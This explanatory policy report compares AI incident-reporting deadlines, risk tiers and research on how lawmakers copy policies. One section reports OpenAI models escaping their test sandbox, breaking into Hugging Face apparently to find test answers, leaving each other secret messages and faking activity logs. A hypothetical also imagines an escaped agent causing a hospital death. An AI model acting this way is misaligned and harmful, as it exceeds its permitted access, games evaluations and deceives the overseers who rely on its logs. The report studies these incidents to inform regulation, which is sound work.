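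South Korea published a draft safety notice in September 2025 for AI systems above its 10^26 threshold. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, it required a submission within seven days of a serious incident, and within a month of a material change or a new risk. The drafts refer to the EU AI Act and to an American risk-management framework, but seven days isn't one of the EU's deadlines for companies. A week is such an obvious choice that its source can't be inferred from the number alone.

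### When does the clock start?

The rules also differ on when a deadline starts, almost as much as on how long it lasts. Suppose an AI agent built on a frontier model escapes its developer's control, changes the settings of a hospital's software and causes a patient's death. To compare only the deadlines, suppose too that all these rules apply.

- On Monday 1 March 2027 at 09:00, the patient dies.
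- On Wednesday 3 March at 09:00, the developer finds logs showing that its model was in the hospital's system. It now suspects that the model caused the death.
- On Wednesday 10 March at 09:00, the developer's investigation confirms it.

| Rule | Limit for this incident | What starts the clock | Last moment to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 72 hours | Facts that support a reasonable belief | Saturday 6 March, 09:00 |
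| New York | 72 hours | Knowledge or reasonable belief, in the June 2025 version | Saturday 6 March, 09:00 |
| South Korea's draft notice | 7 days | The incident | 8 March |
| AI Act, Article 73 | 10 days | Awareness of the incident | 13 March |
| EU code of practice | 10 days | Awareness that the model was involved | 13 March |
| California | 15 days | Discovery of the incident | 18 or 25 March |

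California has two dates because its reporting section does not define "discovering". A cautious company would count from 3 March, when it found the logs, but a less cautious one could argue that it only suspected an incident that day and discovered it a week later.

Under Article 73, the 10 days can also run from when the deployer (the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident. If the hospital realised on 1 March that its software had caused the death, the deadline could be 11 March. The deadlines are also only outer limits. For a death, the company must report immediately once it suspects a causal relationship, so a company that suspected one on 3 March and waited until 13 March would have broken the rule even if it reported within the 10 days.

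Deadlines of different lengths can end on the same day if they have different triggers. If Illinois's 72 hours ran from confirmation, they would end on 13 March, the same day as the EU's 10 days. A confirmation trigger also rewards slow investigation, because the deadline never starts running for a company that doesn't finish investigating. The Illinois law's "reasonable belief" wording reduces this problem, because a company can't delay its deadline just by declining to draw the obvious conclusion from facts it already has.

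Now suppose the developer notices at 15:00 on 3 March that the agent still has access to a second hospital. California and Illinois both require the developer to warn a suitable authority by 15:00 on 4 March. The two states therefore have the same deadline in an emergency, and the difference between 72 hours and 15 days affects only the formal report.

### A hack that California's deadline did not cover

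In the summer of 2026, an incident involving OpenAI's models fell outside the definition altogether. OpenAI was internally testing how well the models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected their isolated test environment to the outside, and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to look for the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions in a matter of hours.

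OpenAI did not have to report any of this to California. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" (Mission Local (2026)). Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model must be reported only if it causes death, bodily injury, or harm on the scale of a catastrophe.

The July 2025 version of the bill could well have covered the hack, a break-in at another company, because its definition of a critical safety incident included a loss of control that caused "damage to rights in money or property". By September, legislators had removed those words. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the change among the concessions to opponents, describing it as limiting certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". The bill now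 counted only physical or catastrophic harm. In this case, the change mattered far more than the length of the reporting deadline.

SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt. Mission Local, citing an investigation by the research organisation METR, reports that OpenAI's agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The law makes an exception for evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", and KQED took this exception to cover OpenAI's test. That reading is debatable because the test was meant to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But the law also requires the deception to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and the state may have decided that it did not.

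If the law had applied in this case, the due date for a report would also have depended heavily on which event started the clock. OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. If that had started the clock, even a 15-day deadline would have expired by mid-June, weeks before Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. But Hugging Face had found and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. If the clock had started only when OpenAI made that connection, even a report within one hour would have come too late to help contain the attack.

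Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Others drew a similar lesson about SB 53. In August OpenAI itself asked California to expand the law's safeguards (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November his office announced further steps towards mandatory standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

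### What reports under SB 53 have shown

After almost a year, the public still can't tell whether 15 days is a good deadline. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised annual summaries, but the first is not due until January 2027. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

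Legislators had hardly any data on how long incident reporting takes when they set the deadline. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, a Stanford group that studies openness in the AI industry found that only three of 13 companies regularly carried out incident reports (CalMatters (2025)). Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the working group's report, belongs to the Stanford group.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, is the fullest study of how California should apply SB 53. It describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and then checks what they say about them. The report counts the handling of incident information among the early choices that will shape the system for years, and says California will need to make sure enough information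 about serious incidents reaches the government. One of the writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, so the advice may have some influence there. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the governor's working group and now works at Anthropic.

If SB 53's main purpose is to produce evidence, the scope of reporting matters more than its speed. Regulators can still learn from a complete report filed on the fifteenth day, but a shorter deadline won't help them learn from incidents that nobody has to report.

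### Speed and accuracy

The main argument for a short deadline is that somebody may still be able to limit the harm. If thieves have stolen a model's weights, the authorities can try to stop them from spreading, and other developers can check whether they have the same weakness. If a model has helped someone make a pathogen, a delay of a few days could mean that more people become ill. This is a good argument for a rule like the 24-hour one, which applies to continuing danger and sends the warning to people who can act on it. It is a weaker argument for a 72-hour deadline in every case, because attacks like the one on Hugging Face are over within hours, and a report doesn't limit the harm if the office that receives it only files it.

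The case for a longer deadline is that early reports are often wrong. In the hospital example, the developer would have to report to Illinois four days before it knew whether its model had caused the death. Writing to regulators also takes staff away from investigating, and an agency that receives many false alarms may miss a real incident.

Most of the rules already address the risk of inaccurate early reports by letting a company report twice. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, and California allows amendments. A company can say within three days that something has happened and explain it later. False alarms remain a drawback, but they should be rare under the state laws because the definitions are so narrow. An agency that expects a handful of reports a year can handle a few that turn out to be nothing.

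On balance this slightly favours 72 hours over 15 days for the first report, but it gives no reason to prefer 72 hours to 48 or 96. There is better support for setting a very short deadline when danger is continuing and a longer one for the full account, as the EU code, California and Illinois all do in some form.

Better evidence could start to arrive in January 2027, when a developer with a serious incident will have to report it to New York and Illinois within 72 hours but will have up to 15 days to report it to California. Companies may send all three states the same document on the third day, in which case California's deadline will hardly matter. If they use the extra time, officials could compare the early and late reports to see what the additional 12 days added or corrected.

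## How did risk tiers spread, and what supports the number of tiers?

The EU AI Act is best known for having four risk tiers, but none of its articles lists all four. Unlike a deadline or a revenue floor, the number of tiers doesn't have to be written into the law. When the European Commission proposed the act in April 2021, its explanatory memorandum listed three categories of risk and its press release listed four. A foreign drafter who copies "the EU's four tiers" is therefore copying a summary of the law.

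### What a tier does

The EU act's top tier bans some practices, such as manipulating people in ways that cause serious harm, or scoring them on their social behaviour and treating them badly for it.

Most of the act's duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that already needs an independent check under EU law, or because its use is on a list covering eight areas, including hiring, policing and border control. The company that sells a high-risk system has to manage the system's risks, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and confirm before the sale that the system meets the requirements.

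For some other systems, the act requires only disclosure. Chatbot providers must let people know they are talking to a machine, and anyone who publishes deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) generally has to label them. The act imposes almost no requirements on most other software, such as spam filters and video games.

These categories can overlap, so they don't quite form a ranking. A chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk and also has to identify itself as a machine. The act also has a separate class for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which depends on the model itself rather than on any particular use. A model is presumed to belong to this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A careful reader could therefore count three, four or five tiers.

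### Four levels, five levels and two

Canada's federal government adopted four impact levels in 2019 in its directive on automated decision-making, which covers decisions that departments make about people, such as whether to grant a benefit. A department answers a questionnaire about its system, and the score determines the level. A score of up to 25% of the maximum is Level I, and each further quarter adds a level. At Levels III and IV, which cover scores above 50%, a human must make the final decision. There is no particular reason for harm to become more serious at exactly 50%, though equal quarters are a tidy way to divide a scale.

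Germany's Data Ethics Commission, a group of experts advising the federal government, proposed five risk levels in October 2019. They ranged from no special rules for harmless systems to a complete ban on the most dangerous ones. The levels in between added stronger controls, such as approval before use and, at a higher level, continuous monitoring by the authorities.

The European Commission's white paper of February 2020 had only two categories, high-risk and everything else. An AI application would be high-risk if both its sector and its specific use were risky. So within about a year, three public bodies had arrived at four, five and two levels.

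Before proposing the AI Act, the Commission compared five options:

- a voluntary label for trustworthy AI
- separate laws for particular uses and sectors
- one general law with duties graded by risk
- the same law, with voluntary codes of conduct for AI that was not high-risk
- one general law with the same requirements for all AI

The Commission chose the graded law with codes of conduct. In comparing these options, it tested whether to grade duties by risk but not how many grades to have, although it knew of the German scheme with five. In its public consultation, 42.5% of respondents supported limiting new requirements to high-risk AI and 30.6% had doubts. This is some support for having a high-risk category, but not for any particular number of other categories.

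More work went into the list of high-risk uses than into the number of tiers. Officials started with 132 uses of AI from a draft technical report by international standards bodies and added others. They judged each by criteria such as how severe the harm could be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether the people affected could opt out. They also dropped the white paper's test of whether a whole sector was risky, because software that files documents for a court can be harmless even though courts are a sensitive setting. The Commission acknowledged that good evidence of harm from AI was scarce, so its list rested largely on judgement. Still, another government could inspect the criteria and reapply them, which it couldn't do for the number of tiers.

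The Commission also considered giving companies only general criteria and letting them decide whether their own systems were high-risk. This approach might have caught dangerous uses missing from the list, but the Commission rejected it because companies would face more uncertainty and higher costs. Kazakhstan and Vietnam later chose versions of this approach.

### What the adopters took

The table compares five laws and bills by the parts that resemble the EU's scheme.

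| Law or bill | Levels of risk | Strictest permitted category | Uses in that category | Bans | Copying from the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 act, replaced in 2026 | No numbered levels | "High-risk" | Own list, including housing and insurance | None | Inferred |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | No numbered levels | "High-impact" | Own list, including nuclear safety | None | Inferred |
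| Brazil, Bill 2338, Senate version | Two named categories | "High risk" | Similar to the EU's list, with additions | Yes, called "excessive risk" | Inferred |
| Vietnam, 2025 law | Three; four in the draft | "High-risk" | Own list of 46 systems | Yes, separate from the levels | Stated for the high-risk safeguards; inferred for the draft's four levels |
| Kazakhstan, 2025 law | Three, plus three levels of autonomy | "High risk" | No list in the law; owners classify their systems | Seven | Inferred |

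Only Vietnam's draft had the familiar four risk levels, and Vietnam dropped one before the law passed. The label "high-risk" spread much more widely than the number of levels.

### Vietnam goes from four to three

Vietnam's science minister, Nguyen Manh Hung, presented a draft AI law to the National Assembly on 21 November 2025. According to VietNamNet's *AI law draft sets out strict penalties and fake content warnings*, it had four risk levels: unacceptable, high, medium and low. *Vietnam's Draft AI Law*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie, had already described the scheme as mirroring the EU's. That is a good inference, because the draft turned the four tiers usually used to summarize the EU's scheme into explicit legal levels.

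The Vietnamese government also acknowledged foreign models. *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the state-run Vietnam News Agency, says the safeguards for high-risk systems draw on "models from the EU and the Republic of Korea". This acknowledgment covers the safeguards, not the number of risk tiers. The two models also weren't independent, since South Korea had based much of its own act on the EU's.

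The Assembly passed the law on 10 December with three risk levels. MLex's *Vietnam passes first AI law, removes revenue-based penalties* (2025) reports that legislators cut the number from four and put the prohibitions in separate provisions. The law still has four tiers if the prohibitions are counted as one, as is usual for the EU's tiers. The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still bans manipulating people through deception and exploiting vulnerable groups, but does so in Article 7, two articles before the levels begin. Its medium-risk level is essentially the EU's disclosure category, covering systems that could mislead users who don't realise they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content.

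The number of tiers doesn't show the real changes. Baker McKenzie listed real-time biometric identification (recognising people by their faces or other physical features) in public places, without safeguards, among the uses that the draft would have banned. Article 7 doesn't mention it, and the government later listed one form of it, at transport hubs, as high-risk. Vietnam is also stricter than the EU on medium-risk systems. A company must prepare a file to justify its classification and notify the ministry before it puts the system into service, whereas the EU only requires it to tell users.

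Vietnam also dropped the EU's separate class for powerful models. An October 2025 draft, *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), defined systemic risk from general-purpose models, but the final law does not. index.vn's *Classification of AI system risk levels into high, medium and low* reports that the government's decree applies the levels to AI systems, and to models only when they are part of a system.

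### Kazakhstan keeps the labels and changes the test

The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which became law that November, also has three levels, called minimal, medium and high risk, but the resemblance to the EU's tiers is mostly in the names. The law sorts systems by the damage that could follow from their "disruption or termination", while the EU's test mainly concerns what a system can do to people while it is working.

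Suppose a company uses AI to sort job applications, and the software consistently gives women lower scores. In the EU this is a high-risk use. In Kazakhstan, the owner would classify the software by what would happen if it failed. Recruiters would have to read the applications themselves, and the extra time and money this would take fits the law's description of medium risk. The discrimination would still break the law's general principle of fairness, but it would not raise the system's risk level.

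The test probably comes from Kazakhstan's existing rules on information technology. The law tells owners to choose a level under the country's rules for classifying "information technology objects", and loss of service is a natural way to rank computer systems, though a poor way to rank the harms that most of the EU's list is about.

The bans are much better evidence of copying than the three levels. Kazakhstan prohibits assessing and classifying people "over a certain period of time based on their social behaviour" or their known, assumed or predicted personal characteristics. The EU's ban on social scoring has the same phrase about time and behaviour, followed by "known, inferred or predicted" characteristics. The Kazakh text is an unofficial translation, so the translator may have brought it closer to the EU's English, but the order of ideas is too unusual to be a coincidence. The Legal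 500's *Draft Law of the Republic of Kazakhstan “On Artificial Intelligence”*, a legal commentary, also concluded that the draft was partly based on the EU act.

Kazakhstan copied the EU's description of social scoring but left out its main limit. The EU bans social scoring only if the score leads to unfair treatment, either in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to the behaviour. The Kazakh law bans the classification itself, except where another law allows it. Read literally, the ban could cover an ordinary credit score if no other law allows it.

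Kazakhstan also sorts systems by autonomy, into low, medium and high, which makes nine possible combinations with its three risk levels. A highly autonomous system is one whose decisions a human cannot correct or cancel. The law leaves the special rules for these systems to other legislation.

### Colorado drops the label

In May 2024, Colorado enacted the first broad US state AI law. It regulated "high-risk" systems, defined as those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, consequential decisions about people. Alston & Bird, a law firm, lists education, employment, financial services, healthcare, housing and insurance among the areas it covered. The National Law Review calls the approach similar to the EU's, but the copying is inferred and seems limited to the label and the general idea. Colorado's list included housing, which the EU's doesn't, and left out policing and border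 control, which the EU's includes. It looks more like the list of areas covered by American anti-discrimination law.

Colorado's 2024 act never took effect. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaces it from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that a pending lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay that date. The new law drops the "high-risk" category and regulates "automated decision-making technology" when it materially influences a consequential decision.

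According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026), the law still covers the same areas: employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare, education and essential government services. The part that Colorado gave up most likely came from Europe, while this list probably didn't. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that companies also no longer have to carry out impact assessments or maintain a risk management framework, though Goodwin doesn't think the new law severely weakens the old one's protections.

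Europe may have influenced this retreat as well. Goodwin lists the EU's agreement in May 2026 to delay parts of the AI Act among the signs of growing concern about overregulation. According to the Council of the European Union, ambassadors confirmed that agreement the day before Polis signed Colorado's changes. The agreement can't have been the main cause, because a legislative committee had recommended the changes and Colorado's legislature had passed them by 12 May.

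### South Korea and Brazil

South Korea's AI Basic Act has one category for sensitive uses, "high-impact" AI, a name Park traced to a Canadian bill. It covers uses that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in fields that the act names. Several of these fields, such as hiring and the supply of energy and water, are also on the EU's list. Others, such as the safety of nuclear facilities, are more local choices. The act also requires labels on AI-generated content and sets safety duties for models above its compute threshold, so it has counterparts to most of the EU's categories.

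The Korean act has no banned category, so it doesn't forbid a system that the EU would prohibit, though other Korean laws might. The company would have to manage the system's risks if it counted as high-impact, but would have few duties under the act if the system fell outside the named fields. A country that copies the high-risk tier without the banned tier above it still has to decide how to treat the uses that the missing tier would have covered, and they are permitted by default.

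Like the EU act, Brazil's Bill 2338, which the Senate passed in December 2024 and sent to the Chamber of Deputies, has a banned category ("excessive risk") and a regulated one ("high risk"). Its high-risk list overlaps heavily with the EU's, including on education, hiring, access to essential services and border control. It adds self-driving vehicles and help with medical diagnosis, which the EU handles mainly through product law. The bill also bans autonomous weapons, while the EU act does not apply to military AI. The shared structure and overlapping lists make copying likely, but any drafter would think of some of these fields.

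### The same system in different tiers

Risk categories with similar names can cover different systems. Suppose a bank uses AI to score loan applicants, and a loan officer makes every final decision. The EU treats this use as high-risk even though a human makes the final decision. South Korea's act names loan screening, so the system is at least a candidate for the high-impact category. Colorado's new law would apply if the score materially influenced the decision. The system wouldn't be on Vietnam's high-risk list. The Prime Minister of Vietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) includes credit-granting AI only if no credit officer independently approves the decision and the loan is above a threshold set by the central bank.

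Many of the Vietnamese entries have a condition like this, which makes them much easier to apply than a phrase such as "significant damage". Such conditions are also easy to avoid. A bank could take its system off the list by having an officer approve each result, even if the officer had only 30 seconds per loan and almost never disagreed with the software.

The number of risk tiers in a law also does not help predict how it treats a school that uses cameras to read its pupils' emotions. The EU bans this except for medical or safety reasons. Kazakhstan bans it without the person's consent, subject to exceptions in other laws. Vietnam lists AI that monitors learners with biometric or emotional data as high-risk, so a school may use it after an assessment.

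### How many systems are high-risk?

The EU's scheme depends on most AI being outside the high-risk category. In March 2022, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, challenged the Commission's estimate of the high-risk share, which he gave as 10% of all AI systems in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (Voss, 2022). He objected that the act defined high-risk systems broadly, and asked the Parliament's own experts for a substitute assessment.

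The true share of systems that are high-risk matters more than the number of tiers, because it determines whether the authorities can keep up. Suppose a country has 1,000 AI systems and its regulator can examine 50 of them a year. If 10% are high-risk, the regulator can examine half of the high-risk systems. If 40% are, it can examine one in eight. Companies would have much less reason to expect an examination in the second case, even though the law and its tiers would be the same.

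Any such percentage is also hard to estimate because it depends on what counts as one system. If 500 firms buy the same recruitment software, an estimate could count it once or 500 times. General-purpose chatbots, which became popular only after Voss wrote, make the share even harder to estimate, because the same chatbot can draft a birthday message or rank job applicants, and its developer may not know which. An estimate from 2021 or 2022 is therefore weak evidence of the share now, even if it was reasonable then.

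Vietnam has replaced the percentage with a count. Vietnam Briefing's *46 High-Risk AI Systems to Face Enhanced Regulatory Oversight in Vietnam* says the official list has 46 kinds of system in six sectors. Because the list counts kinds of system rather than products, it doesn't show what share of Vietnamese AI is high-risk either, but officials and companies can go through the entries one by one.

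### Does the number of tiers need evidence?

A good defence of tiers is that regulators have limited time and most uses of AI don't deserve much of it. The Commission said it aimed to regulate only where the risks made it necessary, with the smallest burden that would work. Even a crude division directs regulators' attention to hiring software before spam filters. This defence doesn't require showing that risk naturally falls into four levels, just as a hospital can sort emergency patients into five categories without showing that illness has exactly five degrees.

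This defence also suggests a way to choose the number of tiers. A tier is only useful if the law treats the systems in it differently from those in other tiers. The EU act can ban a use of AI, require safeguards, require disclosure or leave it alone, so four tiers make sense. The German experts wanted more kinds of control, so they had a use for a fifth. By this standard, a legislature should decide what it is able and willing to do before it sets the number of tiers. If it copies four tiers but gives two of them the same duties, one is unnecessary. Vietnam's three levels meet this standard because each carries different duties.

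Adding tiers also has a drawback, because each one creates another boundary for companies and regulators to argue about. But with very few tiers, a small difference in use can mean a very large difference in duties, which gives companies a stronger reason to argue. This suggests using a small number of tiers, but it doesn't show whether three is better than five.

The defence works less well for the lists of covered uses. A country can borrow Europe's idea of rationing scrutiny, but where to direct it depends on what AI does in that country, which other laws already apply and what its officials can check. Tran Quang Phuong, a vice chairman of Vietnam's National Assembly, similarly said that risk-based rules had to match the country's practical capacity, according to Hanoi Times' *Vietnam moves to ban harmful AI systems over safety risks*. VJST, a Vietnamese science publication, described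 the draft as drawing selectively on foreign legislation and fitting it to local conditions. Nguyen and Dao (2025), legal scholars in Vietnam, examined the strengths and limits of the EU's approach for lessons Vietnam could use in *A Risk-Based Approach to Artificial Intelligence Regulation*.

Vietnam did write its own list, and the result is very different from Europe's. Seven entries concern ethnic affairs and religion, an area of Vietnamese administration with no counterpart in the EU's eight. One of them covers AI that infers people's ethnicity or religion so that officials can apply administrative measures to them. The other sectors apart from transport have eight entries between them, which leaves transport with

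46 − 7 − 8 = 31

or about two thirds of the list. Many of those are about aviation. They include AI that separates aircraft in flight without a controller's approval, which is obviously dangerous if it fails, but also AI that assigns boarding gates.

The list has no heading for employment, so it omits software that rejects job applicants even though it includes software that assigns gates. Vietnamese officials may have considered hiring and judged it less urgent, or thought that few employers there used AI for it. The decision doesn't include an explanation. The coverage is so uneven that I suspect it partly reflects which ministries proposed the most entries. Writing a local list avoids importing Europe's priorities, but the government still has to show why the local ones are right. The Prime Minister can at least add hiring software without a new law, because Article 13 leaves the list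 to the Prime Minister.

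## Why do lawmakers copy numbers instead of choosing their own?

Vietnam's officials wrote their own list of high-risk uses, but most legislators who needed a figure for an AI law copied an existing one. Political scientists have studied such borrowing for decades, mostly in older policy areas such as smoking, pensions and tax credits. They usually ask why whole policies spread, not why the numbers in them do, but their explanations lead to different expectations about numbers. AI laws are a chance to compare the explanations.

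### Four reasons to copy

*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) distinguished four reasons why one government adopts another's policy. The study examined restrictions on smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants and young people's access to cigarettes in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000.

Officials who *learn* look at how a policy worked elsewhere and adopt it if it succeeded. Officials who *compete* worry about the local economy. A town may hesitate to ban smoking in restaurants if its diners can drive to the next town, though competition can also favour matching rules when both places gain from them. Officials who *imitate* want their city to resemble a leading city and pay little attention to what the policy does. Shipan and Volden compare this to a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did. Officials who are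 *coerced* face pressure from a more powerful government, which may, for example, threaten to withhold money.

If legislators learn from results, we would expect them to wait for results and then adjust the number. If they imitate, we would expect them to copy it quickly and exactly. If they compete with their neighbours, we would expect them to avoid a stricter number than their neighbours have, and if a stronger government pressures them, we would expect them to adopt whatever number it wants.

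These motives are hard to tell apart from outside, so Shipan and Volden used indirect measures. They measured learning by the share of a state's population already living under a local rule, and imitation by whether the nearest bigger city had one. For competition, they divided the population of nearby cities without a rule by the city's own population. They found evidence for all four mechanisms. The effect of imitation faded quickly, while learning and competition lasted longer. Larger cities were less likely to imitate.

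A city that follows its bigger neighbour may also have learned from it. Gilardi (2010) called learning a "particularly elusive hypothesis" and wrote that the evidence on why policies spread is usually ambiguous. Braun and Gilardi (2006) list other mechanisms, including "taken-for-grantedness", where a policy becomes so normal that officials stop considering alternatives.

### Anchoring and other shortcuts

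From the late 1980s, nine Latin American countries set up private pension systems inspired by Chile's. Based on field research in five countries, Weyland argues in *Bounded Rationality in Latin-American Pension Reform* that officials relied on three mental shortcuts.

People using the *availability* shortcut give too much weight to information that is vivid or close at hand. Helga Salinas, the budget director of Bolivia's finance ministry, was looking for a way to curb the country's pension costs when she heard José Piñera, the father of Chile's reform, speak at a business conference. The idea "clicked". In El Salvador, a Chilean consultant hired to advise on modest changes promoted full privatisation instead. A rival scheme from Europe got little attention in the region.

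*Representativeness* leads people to read too much into a small sample. Officials took a few years of excellent returns from Chile's pension funds as proof that the whole system was better.

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first number one is given, even when it carries little information. For example, people give a much higher estimate for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 than for the same product written from 1 to 8, although both equal 40,320. Weyland extends the idea from numbers to whole policies. Reformers often started from a draft copied from Chile, and their later changes mostly affected how the system was run or whom it covered, not its core. Bolivia, El Salvador and Peru had the least expertise and followed Chile most closely, even though Chile's model poorly suited their economies. Costa Rica and Brazil had more experts and departed further from it.

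However, close copying doesn't prove that officials used shortcuts. Meseguer modelled governments as rational learners and found that they would also pay particular attention to nearby countries and good performers. Both theories predict much the same pattern of copying, so telling them apart requires evidence of how officials made their decisions. Weyland was able to interview the officials he studied. For the AI laws, the best substitutes for interviews are committee papers and what lobbyists have told journalists.

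### What happens to numbers in copied text

A legislature might also copy because it lacks the staff to write its own law. Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, tested this on the texts of nearly 400 bills, covering 12 policies that spread between US states from 1982 to 2014. They compared each law with earlier laws on the same policy in other states and kept the highest similarity score. The score is a standard one for detecting plagiarism:

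similarity = Σ(Aᵢ × Bᵢ) ÷ (√ΣAᵢ² × √ΣBᵢ²)

Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the number of times word i appears in the first and second laws. A score of 1 means the laws use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 means they share no words. The researchers multiplied the scores by 100.

Legislatures with less staff, shorter sessions and lower pay copied more. The model predicted that a law in California, which has the most professional legislature, would score 20.7 points lower for copying than one in New Hampshire, which has the least. With another index of professionalism, the gap was about 14 points. Money for staff seemed the most likely reason, but that result was not statistically significant in a check with weaker assumptions.

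Copying may also make laws less effective. Jansa told Route Fifty (2022) that copied laws were about 12% less successful in research on vaping, bullying and organ donation, but that a state still gets most of the benefit from having the policy at all.

The staffing explanation fits the frontier AI laws badly. Hansen and colleagues rate Illinois's legislature as fairly professional, and New York's has no limit on its sessions and met for 458 days over 2009 and 2010. Both states copied anyway. A follow-up study of 18 policies makes this more surprising. Hansen and Jansa (2021), in *Complexity, Resources and Text Borrowing in State Legislatures*, found that states rewrite complex policies more than simple ones, and that even legislatures with few resources do so at about the same rate as the others. A frontier AI law is surely a complex policy. (A large staff may still include nobody who knows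 much about training compute, so legislators could have been short of the relevant expertise without being short of people.)

These scores say almost nothing about numbers. Suppose two laws are identical except that one has "10^26" three times where the other has "10^25" three times, and that the squares of the word counts add up to 100,000 in each. Then

similarity = (100,000 − 3²) ÷ 100,000 = 0.99991

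or 99.99 out of 100. A tenfold difference in the threshold would be invisible.

In *Text as Policy*, Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018) compared bills using an algorithm that biologists use to match genetic sequences. It takes account of word order and finds the longest similar passage in two texts, allowing some gaps and mismatches. They applied it to about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015, comparing each with the 500 that seemed most like it. The median similarity score across roughly 225 million pairs was 18, and only about 43,000 pairs scored above 1,000. A high score was a good sign that an independent organisation had listed both bills under the same policy. But Linder and colleagues say shared text gives only an overall measure of similarity and can't measure a policy's separate features.

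Legislators can copy a clause and still choose their own number. Bills from New Jersey and Georgia share a passage on tax credits, but the taxpayer takes the credit in five equal instalments in New Jersey and four in Georgia. Hansen and colleagues describe a similar case from 2000, when Indiana copied language from a Texas law on abandoned infants but lowered the maximum age at which the authorities would take a child. New York likewise took most of California's text but kept its own 72-hour deadline. Drafters who left 10^26 unchanged could easily have altered it too.

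The largest study of copying in AI bills found surprisingly little of it. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, collected 1,804 state and federal bills from January 2023 to mid-April 2025 and compared them with three model bills, which are templates for legislators to adapt. The human resources company Workday reportedly developed one. The others came from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and from the American Legislative Exchange Council. A bill counted as highly similar if at least ten sentences of the template had a close match in it. Twelve bills resembled the Lawyers' Committee's template, nine resembled Workday's and four resembled the council's:

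(12 + 9 + 4) ÷ 1,804 ≈ 1.4%

Lawmakers could still have copied much more than the study found. It looked for text from three templates, not for text that states took from each other, and its sample ends before SB 53 had a compute threshold. A bill whose drafters copied only a number would have no matching sentences.

Legislators also copy from interest groups. According to a 2015 LSE article on research by Garrett and Jansa, on two of the issues they studied, state legislators tended to work from interest groups' templates rather than from other states' experiments.

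### Germany's 24-hour deadline

Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 gives large social networks 24 hours to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts after a complaint and seven days to remove other unlawful ones. Fines can reach €50 million. *The Digital Berlin Wall* (Mchangama and Fiss, 2019), a report for the Danish think tank Justitia, traced the law's influence abroad. According to its sequel, *The Digital Berlin Wall* (Justitia, 2020), the 2019 report identified at least 13 countries, plus the EU, that had adopted or proposed something similar.

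The countries known to have cited the German law are not the ones known to share its 24-hour deadline. A bill in the Philippines mentioned the law in its preface, a Malaysian minister invoked it, and a Singaporean government paper discussed it. All three countries were legislating against false news, which the German law doesn't specifically cover, and Malaysia's act required removal "immediately". Kenya's guidelines, Vietnam's cybersecurity law and India's draft rules all had a 24-hour limit. Mchangama and Fiss found no public reference to Germany behind Kenya's guidelines or in India's draft, and they mention none for Vietnam. Venezuela allowed six hours from the moment a user published the post.

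Several governments could easily have chosen 24 hours separately, since it is one day. The number was also in use before the German law. A Council of Europe study describes an evaluation of the EU's voluntary code on hate speech, which found that companies removed 70% of the hate speech reported to them within 24 hours. Germany and some of the countries thought to have copied it may have used the same standard.

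Germany's example may have mattered more as a justification. Mchangama and Fiss think it gave governments an excuse as well as a model, since a minister could point to a respected democracy that did something similar. They acknowledge that several of these governments already had harsh rules and might have tightened them anyway. South Korea's reference to an American standard could have similarly justified a lenient threshold by making it look normal.

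A precedent in one country doesn't guarantee that a rule will work in another. France's Avia law resembled Germany's NetzDG, but the French constitutional court struck it down because its restrictions on speech were not "necessary, suitable, and proportionate" (Lewis 2023, *The NetzDG and the Avia Law*).

### Did AI legislators learn, imitate or compete?

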